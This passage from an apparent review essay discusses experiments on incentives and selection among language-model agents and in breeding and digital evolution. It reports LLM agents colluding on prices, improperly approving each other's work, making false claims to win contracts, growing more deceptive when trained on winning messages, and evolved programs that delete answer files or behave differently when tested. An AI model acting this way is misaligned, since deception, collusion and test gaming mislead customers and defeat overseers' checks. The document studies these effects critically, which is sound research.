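Two other experiments separate these effects a little better, but their results differ. In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, Garra (2026) separately tested several remedies on agents that used DeepSeek-V3.1 to set prices. A warning in the prompt reduced prices but often left them above the competitive level. Subtracting expected damages from the agents' profits brought prices close to that level, and adding a competitor that set random prices reduced them further. In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) penalised agents that improperly approved each other's work. An unexplained penalty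 had no significant effect, but the same penalty with a message naming the violation clearly reduced the behaviour in one of three models.

The Cournot results also depend on what counts as collusion. The program fined firms for concentration and specialisation, and the researchers calculated the tiers from the same two quantities. Neither directly measures harm to customers.

If each firm makes 80 units of its cheaper product and 5 of the other, the run counts as severe collusion, even though both products sell for 57.5, less than the Nash equilibrium price of 63. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues say this pattern of production was frequent in an earlier version of Lin and colleagues' experiments. If each firm instead makes 30 units of each product, the run counts as tier 0, even though both products sell at the monopoly price of 70 and each firm earns 1,500, more than in the Nash equilibrium.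 The program might detect that the firms' outputs were suspiciously similar, but that would not change the tier.

Total profits were 16% lower with monitoring and fines than without rules. More competition could explain the drop, but so could the fines themselves. Prices or consumer surplus would have been a better test of competition. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents might learn to game the fixed thresholds.

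### A population that switches all at once

Both regimes in the Cournot study were either on or off, so its results cannot show whether a slightly larger fine would have reduced collusion slightly. *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents* (Qian, 2026) varied the size of the incentives. Qian placed 20 copies of Claude Opus 4.8 on a line of positions numbered 0 to 15 and let them choose where to move in each of 18 rounds. The designer wanted them at position 0. Each agent saw the reward at every position and where its neighbours were.

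An agent at position k received g(12 − |k − 12|), which is zero at position 0 and peaks at 12g at position 12. The designer added a bonus γ at position 0 to counteract the incentive to move away from it. Agents also received a coordination bonus for matching their neighbours' positions. Each agent saw the positions under its own scrambled labels, so a shared preference for a particular label could not make the population converge on one position.

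Qian tested a theory in which the population responds smoothly. If the agents' positions have variance V, the theory predicts that their average distance from the target is proportional to Vg/γ. If the variance stays the same, doubling the bonus should halve the distance. He published this prediction and the rules for judging it before running the experiment.

He used three values of g and three of γ, with eight runs for each of the nine combinations. The payoff at the peak is 12g, which is 3, 8.4 or 24. The bonus is larger than this payoff in three combinations: 6 against 3, 18 against 3, and 18 against 8.4. The table shows the average distance from the target, with these three combinations in bold.

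| Payment at the peak | Bonus γ = 2 | Bonus γ = 6 | Bonus γ = 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (g = 0.25) | 10.22 | **0.00** | **0.00** |
| 8.4 (g = 0.7) | 11.94 | 10.59 | **0.00** |
| 24 (g = 2.0) | 12.04 | 11.92 | 10.56 |

In the bold cells, all 20 agents were exactly on target in every measured round of every run. In the other six cells, most populations gathered at or near the peak, and halfway positions were rare. The agents never stayed spread out enough for the smooth theory to apply, so under Qian's rules the test could neither confirm nor refute it.

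One would expect a step from 20 copies of an agent that compares two numbers and picks the larger. A population of different agents could respond more smoothly, even if each one switched abruptly. The drivers in Sandholm's toll example place different values on a trip, so a higher toll takes a few more drivers off the road. Qian suggests that interventions in populations like his either move the group to another stable outcome or do nothing. If so, a designer who slowly raised a bonus and waited for signs of improvement might give up just before the bonus was large enough to work.

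The experiment does not show exactly where the step occurs. The bonus was at most 75% of the peak payment in the cells where agents gathered near the peak, and at least twice the peak payment in the cells where they were all on target. Qian tested no bonuses between those levels, so the response might be a sudden jump when the bonus equals the peak payment, or a steep but continuous change somewhere in that range.

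### The effect of the random seed

Runs with the same payments sometimes ended differently. When the bonus was between 67% and 75% of the peak payment, one run in eight ended at or very near the target even though the peak paid more. Qian says these populations have two stable outcomes, like the basins of attraction in the stag hunt, and that chance early in the run determines which one they reach.

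The individual runs suggest that the starting conditions affected the outcome more than chance in the model's answers did. Each run had a random seed, a number that determines the program's random choices, and Qian used the same eight seeds in every cell. The three exceptional runs were in three different cells, but all used the same seed. A second seed led the population to about position 10 in each of those cells, and a third led it to between 14 and 15. The seed probably affected the outcome through something fixed at the start, such as the scrambled labels. The evidence for two stable outcomes therefore comes largely from one starting arrangement that Qian used three times.

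The payments also do not fully explain why some populations stayed a few positions from the peak. Qian attributes this to the coordination bonus, which he sets at 1. But with g = 2, an agent gains 2 for each step towards the peak. If the bonus is at most 1 in total, an agent at position 10 would do better to move, even if no others did. The agents may have been following the crowd rather than playing their own best reply.

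In additional runs that he presents as exploratory, Qian started from a peak of 8.4 and a bonus of 6. Raising γ by 0.5 did not bring the population to the target, but lowering g by 0.5 brought all eight runs there. Although both parameters changed by 0.5, the first change adds only 0.5 to the bonus, while the second takes 6 off the peak. The comparison is therefore little evidence of whether designers should generally reward good behaviour or reduce the rewards for bad behaviour.

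All these results come from one author, one advanced model and a stylised task with no hidden information. In two earlier attempts with a much smaller model, Qian found almost no response to the payments. The step is therefore not a property of language models in general, because an agent has to understand an incentive before it can respond sharply to it.

### The same payoffs under different trading rules

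A designer can also keep the payoffs the same and change how the agents interact. In *Artificial Institutions*, Chupilkin (2026) tested this in a market with four buyers, who valued an item at 100, 90, 70 and 50, and four sellers, whose costs were 30, 45, 65 and 85. Each agent could trade once per period and knew only its own value or cost and the results of earlier periods. The greatest possible gain from trade was (100 − 30) + (90 − 45) + (70 − 65) = 120.

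Chupilkin compared five trading rules using four models, with ten markets for each combination of rule and model and five periods in each market. In a call market, everyone submits a sealed offer and a program matches the highest bids with the lowest asking prices. In a continuous double auction, agents arrive one at a time and can accept an existing offer or make a new one. In the two posted-price markets, one side names prices and the other chooses among them. In bilateral bargaining, random pairs trade if the buyer's offer is at least as high as the seller's.

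| Trading rule | Share of possible gains achieved | Trades per period (3 is best) |
|---|---|---|
| Call market | 88.6% | 2.55 |
| Continuous double auction | 71.5% | 2.42 |
| Sellers post prices | 66.5% | 1.52 |
| Buyers post prices | 66.2% | 1.41 |
| Bilateral bargaining | 56.4% | 1.91 |

The rules also changed who benefited. Buyers received 83.7% of the gains when sellers posted prices, but only 14.3% when buyers posted them. The side that posted prices tended to make generous offers that gave the other side most of the gain.

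Part of the difference in efficiency between bargaining and the call market comes from the rules. If everyone bargained honestly, random pairs would still achieve only about 84% of the possible gains on average, because some buyers with high values would meet sellers with high costs. Honest offers in a call market would achieve 100%. The rest of the shortfall comes from the agents' behaviour, and it is larger in bargaining than in the call market.

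No rule was best for every model. Gemini 2.5 Flash achieved 100% of the possible gains in the call market but only 35.2% in the double auction. Claude Sonnet 4.5 achieved 81.4% in the double auction, 63.8% in the call market and 33.2% in bargaining. A designer who tests a rule with one model therefore cannot assume it will work with another. Chupilkin used only one set of values and costs, so the ranking of the rules might also change in a different market.

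### Training a solver and an auditor

Instead of telling agents the incentives, researchers can train them on rewards and leave the rewards out of the prompt. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) did this in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* with two agents based on a small model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. The solver writes a program or declines to answer, and the auditor can write a test intended to expose an error.

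Their starting point is an economic argument about crime, in which offenders weigh the gain from an offence against the chance and cost of getting caught. Suppose a wrong but convincing answer gives the solver an extra benefit Ω, and getting caught costs it D. Sound answers pay better if the probability of an audit is above Ω/D. The auditor earns c for catching a wrong answer, loses f for a false alarm, and pays m for each audit. In equilibrium,

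probability of an audit = Ω/D,

share of sound answers = (c − m)/(c + f).

For example, if Ω = 1, D = 4, c = 3, m = 1 and f = 1, the auditor checks 25% of answers and half of the answers are sound. Doubling the solver's penalty to D = 8 halves the number of audits but leaves the share of sound answers at half, because the auditor has less reason to check a solver that loses more if caught. Raising the auditor's reward to c = 7 increases the share of sound answers to 75%.

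This equilibrium is not generally stable, so learning agents may not settle there. Agarwal and colleagues therefore added a controller that repeatedly chose one of eight reward tables, trained both agents on it for a while, and measured the results. It favoured tables that had worked well but kept trying the others. This is the same two-loop arrangement as in the previous section, except that the designer must also motivate the inspector.

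On programming problems held back from training, wrong answers fell from 61.9% of all responses to 28.6%. They stayed at about 60% with fixed rewards and were at 62.2% when only the solver was trained. The answers the solver did attempt were also correct more often, so the improvement did not come only from declining to answer. Agarwal and colleagues trained each version only once, so some of the difference may be due to luck.

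On a separate set of 400 problems, the adaptive method gave wrong answers to 56.8%, compared with 84% for the version with one of the fixed reward tables. But it declined to answer much more often, solved fewer problems overall than that version, and scored lower than the untrained model on the designer's measure of value.

Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to the change in problem type, but the measure may also be partly responsible. It gives 1 for a correct answer that the auditor accepts, 0.5 for an error that the auditor catches, 0.1 for declining to answer and −1 for an undetected error. A caught error therefore scores five times as much as declining, although Agarwal and colleagues say they prefer declining to a wrong answer.

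## Experiments that let selection act on language-model agents

An agent that has read about a fine can decide to avoid it, but selection also works on agents that have read nothing, because it changes which agents are left. Several experiments now apply selection, or something like it, to language-model agents. The papers often use "evolution" for quite different processes, including training a model on its own winning answers and asking an agent to rewrite its own instructions, so what changed the behaviour needs to be checked in each case.

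### A market whose agents do not know the rules

Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, put populations of 20 agents to work on arithmetic. Every agent ran on the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. The agents differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions that a model receives along with each task. In each of 25 rounds, all 20 agents got the same problem, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936). Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for submitting an answer, right or wrong. The other payments depended on the market:

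- in the accuracy market, a wrong answer cost 500 and the length of the output cost nothing;
- in the token market, each token of output (a word or part of a word) cost 1 and wrong answers cost nothing.

An agent whose balance fell below zero went bankrupt and left the population. To replace it, the program picked one of the five survivors with the highest profit per round and had Claude rewrite that agent's prompt "with variation". The new agent got the rewritten prompt and 1,000 units.

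The agents received no information about the payments or the risk of bankruptcy. They also had no feedback or memory of earlier rounds, so they could not learn or plan. The model that rewrote the prompts received no information about the market either. The population could therefore change only through a bias in the rewriting itself or through selection among the prompts.

The accounts show how strong the selection was. An agent in the accuracy market that answers a fraction a of the problems correctly earns an average of

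100 − 500(1 − a)

per round, so it breaks even at an accuracy of 80%. Agents began at 37%, which means an average loss of 215. In the token market, an agent breaks even at 100 tokens, and agents began at 309, for a loss of 209. The two markets therefore started with almost the same pressure. At these rates of loss, an agent goes bankrupt in its fifth round.

The table shows averages over ten runs of each condition. In the third condition, which had no payments, the program removed agents at random.

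| Condition | Accuracy, first round | Accuracy, last round | Tokens, first round | Tokens, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy market | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Token market | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| Random removal | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

Each market produced the behavior it paid for. The token market also produced agents that got nine out of ten problems wrong, although its payments did not depend on accuracy. Every run in the accuracy market ended with higher accuracy than any run in the token market. By the last round, average accuracy in the accuracy market was high enough for a profit of 70 per round. Average token use in the token market still implied a loss of 60, so selection there had probably not finished.

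The evolved prompts in the accuracy market included "Double-check your calculations" and "Accuracy always takes precedence over speed", while those in the token market included "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory". Rewriting happened to produce the phrases about silence without anyone having ordered the agents to be silent, and agents that had them stayed solvent for longer.

The family trees also show the effect of selection. In eight of the ten token-market runs, all the final agents descended from a single founder. This never happened when agents were removed at random, even though about as many were replaced. In those runs, an average of 6.7 founding lines survived.

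### What the neutral control adds

The neutral control kept the copying and rewriting but had no selection. Each round, the program removed two agents at random and replaced them with rewritten copies of randomly chosen agents.

The control matters because a language model does not rewrite at random. It may tend to make prompts more detailed, for example, which may lead to longer and more accurate answers whichever agents survive. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024) studies such tendencies with chains of models that each rework a text and pass it on. It builds on the theory that consistent changes in copying can move very different starting texts towards the same stable form, called an attractor, without any selection.

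In the neutral control, the selection term of the Price equation is zero on average, so any consistent change must come from the other term, which measures the effect of imperfect copying.

Accuracy rose from 38% to 67% under the control. The rise was not statistically significant across ten runs after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.12), but Pilgrim and colleagues do not rule out a bias in the rewriting. The accuracy market raised accuracy by 57 percentage points from the first round, but finished only 27 points above the control. The token market lowered accuracy by 27 points from the first round and finished 57 points below the control.

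The control may overstate the effect of rewriting in the accuracy market, because it replaced 48 agents per run, compared with about 19 in that market, which gave any bias in the rewriting more chances to accumulate. Even so, both differences in accuracy and the token market's lower token use are statistically significant. The accuracy market's higher token use is not significant (443 against 383, p = 0.21), so rewriting alone might explain it.

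### Why charging for tokens ruined accuracy

Across all 1,751 agents, average accuracy correlated with average token use at 0.82. Multiplying five-digit numbers takes many intermediate steps, and because the researchers had switched off the model's extended thinking, an agent could work through those steps only by writing them in its ordinary output. The correlation was almost as strong under random removal (0.78), so selection did not create it. Accuracy fell in the token market for the same reason that initiative fell in the earlier example of selection against aggression.

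Pilgrim and colleagues chose arithmetic because researchers already knew that models calculate better when they write out their reasoning, so a designer could have predicted this failure. The more worrying cases would involve traits that nobody knows are linked, and the experiment cannot show how common those are.

Pilgrim and colleagues leave charging for both errors and tokens to a follow-up, but their averages allow a rough guess at the result. With both charges at the original rates, an agent like those at the end of the accuracy market would earn 100 − 30 − 443, a loss of 373 per round. One like those at the end of the token market would earn 100 − 450 − 160, a loss of 510. Selection would favour the accurate agent, although both would go bankrupt within three rounds unless the payment per answer rose. If the fine for an error were below about 337, the token-market agent would do better.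 An agent between these two extremes might beat both, so this is only an illustration, but it suggests that fines for errors have to outweigh what an agent saves by skipping the work.

The designer must also be able to detect errors. That is easy in arithmetic, and in many real markets customers would stop using an agent that was usually wrong. Pilgrim and colleagues point out that in other areas nobody can check the answers, or nobody does, while almost everyone watches the cost of tokens.

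The experiment used one model and one kind of task, and the researchers adjusted the rewriting instruction, the population size and the number of rounds in a pilot. The agents did not trade, communicate or set prices. Pilgrim and colleagues describe the design as similar to an evolutionary algorithm with an economic measure of fitness. This design is a poor model of any actual market, but for the same reason its result is fairly easy to interpret.

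### Cooperation over generations

An earlier experiment combined selection with agents that knew the rules. Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, had groups of 12 agents play a donor game. Each agent starts with 10 units. In each of 12 rounds, the program pairs the agents, and one member of each pair decides how much to give the other, who receives double that amount. If everyone always gave everything, agents would finish with an average of 30,720 units, but an individual donor keeps more by giving nothing. No two agents meet twice, so a donor can't expect the recipient to give anything back. Donors can see what the recipient gave in the previous round, what the recipient's partner had given before that, and so on for up to three steps. Giving can therefore benefit a donor if others reward generosity.

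The six richest agents survived to the next generation. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and scores, then wrote their own strategies. Each run lasted ten generations, with five runs for each of three models.

Average wealth rose over the generations with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did not reliably rise with Gemini 1.5 Flash, and fell slightly with GPT-4o. The same selection rule can therefore have opposite effects on different models. All three models are now old, so their ranking does not predict how current models would rank.

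Results also differed between runs of the same model. Cooperation failed to develop in two of the five Claude runs, where first-generation donors gave away an average of 44% and 47% of their wealth, compared with 50%, 53% and 54% in the other three. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that groups below some threshold of initial generosity end up in mutual defection, much as in the stag hunt, but five runs are too few to establish this.

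In another version, donors could spend some of their own wealth to destroy twice as much of the recipient's. Claude agents became richer on average and Gemini agents much poorer. Gemini agents used this punishment in 14% of encounters and Claude agents in only 0.06%. If the option helped the Claude agents, it must have done so mainly as a threat, but results varied so much between runs that their gains may have been due to chance.

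It is unclear how much of the change in cooperation came from selection. New agents knew the goal, read the survivors' advice and reasoned about how to improve it, rather than simply copying the survivors. Vallinder and Hughes observed that new Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors, and new GPT-4o agents less generous, which could make cooperation rise or fall without any selection. There is also some sign of selection, which favoured more generous agents in six generations of the best Claude run and two of the best GPT-4o run. A neutral control that kept a random half of each generation and passed on their advice would have helped separate the two effects. Pilgrim and colleagues mention the lack of such a control as a difference between the two designs.

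Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, avoided the problem by fixing the strategies in advance. Three newer models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini) each wrote hundreds of strategies for three social dilemmas and translated them into code. Half the strategies came from prompts asking for a collective attitude and half from prompts asking for a selfish one. In the simulation, 512 users each chose a model and an attitude, and tended to copy users who had earned more. The simulation used the same copying formula that Duong and colleagues used for finite populations.

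Here, selection through imitation produced mainly selfish populations when groups were larger, and welfare was low. The payoffs help explain why group size matters. In one of the games, the program doubles each contribution of 1 and divides it equally, so a contributor gets back 0.5 in a group of four but only 0.03 in a group of 64. Players also see only how many others cooperated, not which ones, so they cannot reward or punish individuals as the donors could.

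### Training on the messages that win

Selection can also act on a model's outputs, with the winning outputs then used for training. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two small open models write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts about news stories. Each model wrote two messages for each product, candidate or story, and 20 simulated readers chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the message that most readers preferred. A second method, called text feedback, also trained the model to predict the readers' comments. Both methods are forms of learning, because no agents replace one another.

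For text feedback, the table shows the trained model's win rate against its untrained version (50% would be a tie) and the share of messages that a detector based on GPT-4o flagged as deceptive. The detector checked for misrepresentation of the product in sales and for disinformation in elections and social media.

| Task | Model | Wins against untrained version | Flagged before training | Flagged after training |
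|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Deception increased in five of the six cases, even though the prompts told the models to be truthful. In one sales pitch, for example, the trained model described a watch case as silicone, though the product description did not mention silicone. Populist rhetoric in election messages rose from 26.7% to 29.9% for Qwen and from 23.0% to 25.0% for Llama. The share of social media posts that encouraged harmful behaviour rose from 1.6% to 1.9% and from 1.0% to 1.4%.

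Performance and dishonesty did not always rise together. Qwen barely improved at sales but became more deceptive, while Llama became better at attracting readers on social media and spread less disinformation. Most of the changes were also small in absolute terms. For example, Llama's misrepresentation in sales rose from about 23 to 26 per thousand pitches.

The paper's abstract pairs results from separate experiments, which changes how some of the trade-offs look. For Llama, it reports a 6.3% increase in sales from the simpler training method alongside a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing from text feedback. With the simpler method, deceptive marketing rose by 5.7%. For elections, the abstract pairs Llama's gain with Qwen's increases in harmful behavior. Its social media figures come from the same experiment, in which Qwen gained 7.5 percentage points and disinformation rose from 1.7% to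 4.8% in the table, a relative increase of 189%.

The improvement in persuasion carried over to people. Human participants preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), close to the 55.9% in simulation. The increase in deception is less certain. When El and Zou repeated the training with simulated readers described by age, income and similar facts instead of biographies, the models again won more often and produced more misrepresentation and populism. But election disinformation did not change on average, and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell slightly.

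El and Zou compared the trained models with the untrained version and with each other, but they had no equivalent of a neutral control, which would be a model trained on messages picked at random from the same pairs. If its messages also became more deceptive, the cause would be the training procedure and not the readers' preferences.

### Agents that rewrite their own instructions

An agent can also change without selection or training if it revises its own prompt. *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) studied this with agents that bid for contracts. In one of its 50 scenarios, a client wants a website within 14 days for at most $5,000. One bidder charges $3,500 but needs 21 days, and the other needs 10 days but charges $6,500, so neither can honestly promise what the client wants. The client, played by GPT-4o, sees only what the bidders claim, while a separate auditor compares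 the claims with the facts.

After bidding, an agent learned whether it had won, reflected on how to do better, and rewrote its strategy. The table shows results before and after the rewrite for six models whose initial prompts did not mention deception.

| Model | Contests won | Contests with a false claim | Turns with a false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 8% → 44% | 88% → 94% | 52% → 68% |
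| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4% → 20% | 84% → 92% | 40% → 60% |
| Kimi-K2 | 2% → 32% | 88% → 92% | 44% → 56% |
| GPT-5 | 6% → 48% | 94% → 98% | 64% → 78% |
| Grok-4 | 10% → 40% | 86% → 90% | 36% → 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4% → 36% | 90% → 96% | 54% → 70% |

The agents became more deceptive, but they had been deceptive from the start. Ying and colleagues describe deception as an evolutionarily stable strategy, but the experiment had no population in which one strategy could invade another. Each agent had the goal of winning and revised itself only once.

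Some of the starting figures are also hard to explain. They come from contests in which each bidder sends one message and the client has to choose a winner, but the two bidders' win rates add up to at most 12% instead of 100%. The last two columns should also start at the same values, because with one message per contest, a contest contains a false claim exactly when that message does. The size of the improvement is therefore doubtful, though the direction is the same for every model.

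Further tests used three models, ten scenarios and prompts that allowed deception. Before the rewrite, some agents received advice to deceive, and others received advice not to lie because being caught would ruin their reputation. With the honest advice, Gemini won every contest in the scenarios it had practised on, so deception was not necessary for winning. But agents given this advice still made false claims in about 40% of their turns, and Gemini and Kimi told more lies per contest than agents without advice.

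Strategies based on deception worked better in new scenarios. Those developed by Gemini and Qwen won every contest, while Qwen's honesty-guided strategy won 67%. This is unsurprising because lying carried no penalty. Despite the warning about being caught, the client never discovered the truth, and the agents had no lasting reputations. An experiment in which clients sometimes checked claims and excluded liars would be a fairer test of whether competition favours deception.

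In the version that Ying and colleagues call "neutral", agents received no advice, but they still learned whether they had won and were instructed to maximise their own utility. It was therefore not a neutral control, which would have had agents rewrite their strategies without knowing the result or having a reason to change in any particular direction.

### One optimiser for two sellers

An outside model can also make the revisions. Tian (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents*, simulated markets in which two GPT-5.2 agents each set the price of one product for 30 periods. Both agents followed the same strategic advice. After each batch of four markets, another language model read the records and improved the advice. This model could not include specific prices in the advice or use it to pass secrets between the sellers.

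Over three rounds of revision, the advice became a detailed guide to pricing relative to a rival. Sellers were to keep a stable discount, avoid matching the rival's price exactly, and "ratchet" their prices upward when the rival's rose. If both sellers do this, their prices can rise together without communication.

The agents already charged more than the competitive level without any optimised advice, like the firms in the Cournot experiment. Optimising the prompts did not significantly change total profit, but it improved coordination. After the third revision, each seller's profit was closer to what it would earn under a monopoly (p = 0.03). This is fairly weak evidence, because there were three revisions to compare with the starting point and Tian reports no correction for multiple tests. The optimised sellers also priced steadily in four markets that the optimiser had not seen.

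No selection took place, because each new version of the advice replaced the old one whether or not it had performed better. The optimiser tried to maximise the two sellers' combined profit, as a cartel would, and gave both the same advice. The experiment is therefore a reasonable model of competitors who use the same pricing consultant. Testing whether competition by itself leads to such advice would require giving each seller its own optimiser, working only for that seller's profit.

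## Selective breeding and digital evolution

Breeders steer animals and plants by deciding which of them reproduce. The animals don't know the breeder's aims, just as the agents in Pilgrim and colleagues' market didn't know about its payments. Breeding has a far longer record than selection among language-model agents, and one experiment with hens shows that the results can depend heavily on whether the breeder compares individuals or groups.

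### Hens selected by the cage

Hens that share a cage may peck one another, sometimes fatally. A breeder who wants more eggs would usually keep the offspring of the best layers. In *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages* (1996), William Muir selected whole cages instead. He began in 1982 with a line of White Leghorns, a common egg-laying breed, housed the daughters of each father together, and kept or rejected each family as a group. Each cage held nine birds, according to *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare*, a review of such experiments.

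Between the second and sixth generations, the share of hens that died within a year fell from 68% to 8.8%. Average survival rose from 169 to 348 days, and living hens laid on 68% of days, up from 52%. Eggs per hen housed, which also counts the hens that died, rose from 91 to 237 a year. Most of that gain came from longer lives, since survival doubled while the laying rate rose by about 30%.

Muir also kept an unselected line in one-bird cages, where no hen could peck another. Its mortality was 9.1%, so by the sixth generation the selected hens in shared cages died no more often than unselected hens housed alone. This comparison doesn't show how unselected hens would have fared in shared cages by then, and better care could have contributed to the improvement. In a companion paper, Craig and Muir (1996) compared the behaviour of the selected line, the unselected line and a commercial strain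 in 12-hen cages, with beaks untrimmed. In another paper from the project, Hester, Muir and colleagues (1996) describe the selected line as having better survival, higher production and less feather loss in shared cages.

### Why selecting the best hen can backfire

A hen's genes can affect her own egg production and also that of her cage-mates. *Methods to address poultry robustness and welfare issues through breeding* calls the first a direct effect and the second an associative, or social, effect. If a hen's genes change her own production by d and that of each cage-mate by s, then in a cage of n hens she changes the total by

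d + (n − 1)s.

Suppose a hen takes food from her eight cage-mates, so that she lays 10 more eggs a year and each of them lays 5 fewer. She now lays 15 more than any of them, so a breeder who keeps the best layer in each cage will choose her. But her net effect on the cage is 10 − 8 × 5 = −30 eggs a year. If her descendants fill a whole cage and all behave as she did, each hen gains 10 eggs from her own bullying and loses 40 to that of the others. Each therefore lays 30 fewer eggs a year than she would in a cage without bullies, even though the breeder selected for high egg production.

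A cage with one bully produces 30 fewer eggs than a cage with none, so a breeder who compares cages will reject the bully's cage. The harm a hen does to her cage-mates is an externality, and selection by cage includes that harm in her family's fitness. The breeder does not need to know which hen pecked which, or even that pecking was the problem.

Muir's experiment did not include a line selected hen by hen, so it does not test this explanation directly. An experiment with Japanese quail, described in the rabbit paper *Interaction of direct and social genetic effects with feeding regime*, comes closer. Researchers selected two lines for weight at six weeks while restricting access to food. In one line they counted only direct effects, and in the other they also counted the estimated effects on other birds. Over 23 rounds of selection, the second line gained about 0.5 grams per round. The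 first gained no weight, and its mortality rose. Both changes were only about twice their margins of error, but a later experiment with the same population confirmed the results.

The problem also occurs in insects and plants. The review that describes Muir's cages also reports that Wade could raise or lower the population size of flour beetles by selecting groups, but not by selecting individuals. Goodnight got the same result for leaf area in *Arabidopsis*, a common laboratory plant. According to the review, this suggests that genes that help a plant tend to hurt its neighbours.

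### When group selection works

Biologists have long argued about whether selection between groups matters in nature. *Multilevel Selection with Kin and Non-Kin Groups*, which reports experiments on quail, says that it is favoured when groups are small and consist of close relatives, individuals rarely move between groups, and a failed group leaves no survivors to breed elsewhere. Most biologists think these conditions are too rare for group selection to explain much cooperation in the wild, but a breeder can impose them, as Muir did.

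Relatedness matters because breeders can select between groups only if the groups differ. If a breeder puts nine unrelated hens in each cage, bullies and gentle hens mostly average out. Half-sisters share a quarter of the inherited variation on average, which makes the variance of cage averages three times as large. This gives the breeder larger differences to select on, and a bully is more likely to harm her own relatives. The foraging programs described earlier benefited from an extreme version of this when each group consisted of four copies of one agent.

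A breeder who selects whole cages from 900 hens in 100 cages has only 100 candidates to compare, and rejecting a cage also discards any good hens in it. If hens did not affect one another, the breeder could do better by also using each hen's own record. The case for selecting groups is therefore strongest where individuals can gain by harming one another and the designer cannot measure that harm separately.

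### Selecting whole ecosystems

Breeders can also select among groups that contain several species. In *Artificial ecosystem selection* (2000), William Swenson, David Sloan Wilson and Roberta Elias grew *Arabidopsis* in pots that each contained a community of soil microbes. In one line, they started each new set of pots with soil from the pots with the heaviest plants. In another, they used soil from the pots with the lightest. They took fresh seed from a common stock every time, so any lasting difference between the lines had to come from the soil.

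Over more than a dozen generations, the lines diverged in the direction of selection. But plant weight varied widely from one generation to the next in both lines, and the response was much less steady than in Muir's hens.

Poor inheritance probably explains much of this, since a pot of soil has no genome to copy. Each new pot receives a sample of microbes from its parent, which then compete and multiply in new proportions. If a sample contains on average two cells of a microbe that the plants need, about one sample in seven will contain none. The microbes also evolve within each pot, where selection favours those that grow fastest, whether or not they help the plant. A designer who selects whole teams of adaptive agents could face both problems, because a copy of a successful team may not keep the relationships that made it successful.

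### Engineering what can evolve

Breeders usually take the available variation as given and select from it. In *Towards an engineering theory of evolution* (2021), Simeon Castle, Claire Grierson and Thomas Gorochowski propose that engineers can also design a biological system's capacity to evolve, which they name the "evotype".

Bacteria with an added gene for making a drug spend energy making it, so a mutant that loses the gene grows faster. If such mutants start at one in a million and multiply by 10% more per generation than the rest, they will make up half the population after about 145 generations. An engineer could keep testing cells and discarding the mutants, or could arrange the DNA so that the drug gene overlaps with a gene the cell needs to survive. With this overlap, many mutations that stop production would also kill the cell.

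This leaves the reward for cheating in place but removes many of the ways to cheat, though some mutations may still ruin the drug and spare the essential gene. An engineer may also want to make some mutations easier, such as those in the parts of a protein that need improvement. In either case, the engineer has to know in advance which changes would be harmful or useful, whereas a breeder can find out by trial and error.

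### Programs that met the measure and missed its purpose

Digital evolution carries out the breeder's procedure on a computer, as Cook and Tumer did with their rovers. The researcher writes a formula, called a fitness function, that scores each design. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand stories from researchers in the field, many of whom got designs that scored well but did not do what they wanted.

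In 1994, Karl Sims tried to evolve simulated walking creatures with bodies made of connected blocks. He scored them on their average ground speed over ten simulated seconds. Tall, rigid creatures evolved that fell over instead of walking, and some somersaulted to travel further. Sims fixed the scoring by letting each creature settle before it began, so that tall creatures could no longer gain speed by falling.

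A similar fix failed when Peter Krcah evolved creatures to jump. He first scored them on how high their centre of gravity rose above the ground, which sometimes produced towers that did not move. He then scored them on how high they lifted the block that had started nearest the ground. This produced a long pole with a heavy head, which scored almost ten times as high by toppling over and swinging its foot into the air.

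The program GenProg evolves repairs for faulty software, and a candidate's fitness is the number of tests it passes. Researchers gave it a faulty sorting program and tested whether the output was in order. GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list, which passed because it contained nothing out of order. In another experiment, the tests compared each candidate's output with correct answers stored in files. One candidate deleted the files, and then it and the other candidates received perfect scores. The researchers dealt with such cases by changing the fitness function or forbidding certain actions. For the sorting program, a test could require every input number to appear in the output.

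Charles Ofria wanted to study how digital organisms cope with frequent mutations, so he tried to prevent them from also evolving to replicate faster. He tested every mutant in a separate environment and eliminated any that replicated faster than its parent. Replication rates stayed level for a while and then rose, because the test always supplied the same inputs and the organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received them.

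Ofria changed the test so that its inputs matched those of the normal environment. Organisms then evolved to perform the tasks that sped up replication, but only some of the time. One that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test and could replicate faster afterwards. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking replication in the normal environment along each line of descent and eliminating any organism that outpaced its ancestors. Organisms could then no longer benefit from behaving differently in the test.

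William Punch and a group of physicists used digital evolution to look for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, and got a solution with all the atoms at a single point. The physicists corrected their model, but evolution found another physically impossible arrangement, and they ended the collaboration without finding a fix.

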